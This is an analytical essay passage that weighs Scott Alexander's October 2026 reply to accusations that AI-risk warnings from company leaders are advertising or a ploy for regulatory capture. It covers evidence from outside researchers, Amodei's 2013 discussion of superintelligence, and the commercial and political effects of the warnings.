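In October 2026 Alexander responded to the accusations of advertising, cover and capture. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He co-wrote *AI 2027* and also has financial influence in the movement, since Manifund lists him among 15 evaluators for a grant programme that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

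Alexander's evidence about outsiders is good. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics, and Yoshua Bengio became a campaigner without having been part of a major AI company. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticize OpenAI. Yann LeCun, who is not worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But Alexander does not compare the answers of company and university researchers, so his claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is stronger than his evidence supports.

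His best argument is historical. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. His company did not exist yet, so he can hardly have invented the fear to raise its value. Marcus also grants that people at the companies probably believe what they say.

The argument from sincerity refutes the claim that the leaders made up the danger, but not Serazio's point that they benefit from describing it. A locksmith may honestly fear burglars and still sell more locks by talking about them. Investors can also choose which founders to fund, so a sincere belief may spread because it suits them, and a company's press office can decide which employees' worries to publicise.

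Whether the plots critics allege would be self-defeating depends on the plot. As advertising, the warnings have hurt the companies. Nearly half of Americans in Politico's September poll wanted companies to pause AI development, and Public Citizen and other groups are using executives' own words against them in a lawsuit. But this doesn't rule out a plot, because companies sometimes adopt strategies that fail. Leading the Future began with about $100 million to elect friendly politicians, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The strongest evidence about motives would be the companies' internal messages, some of which may become public through the lawsuit or the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry.
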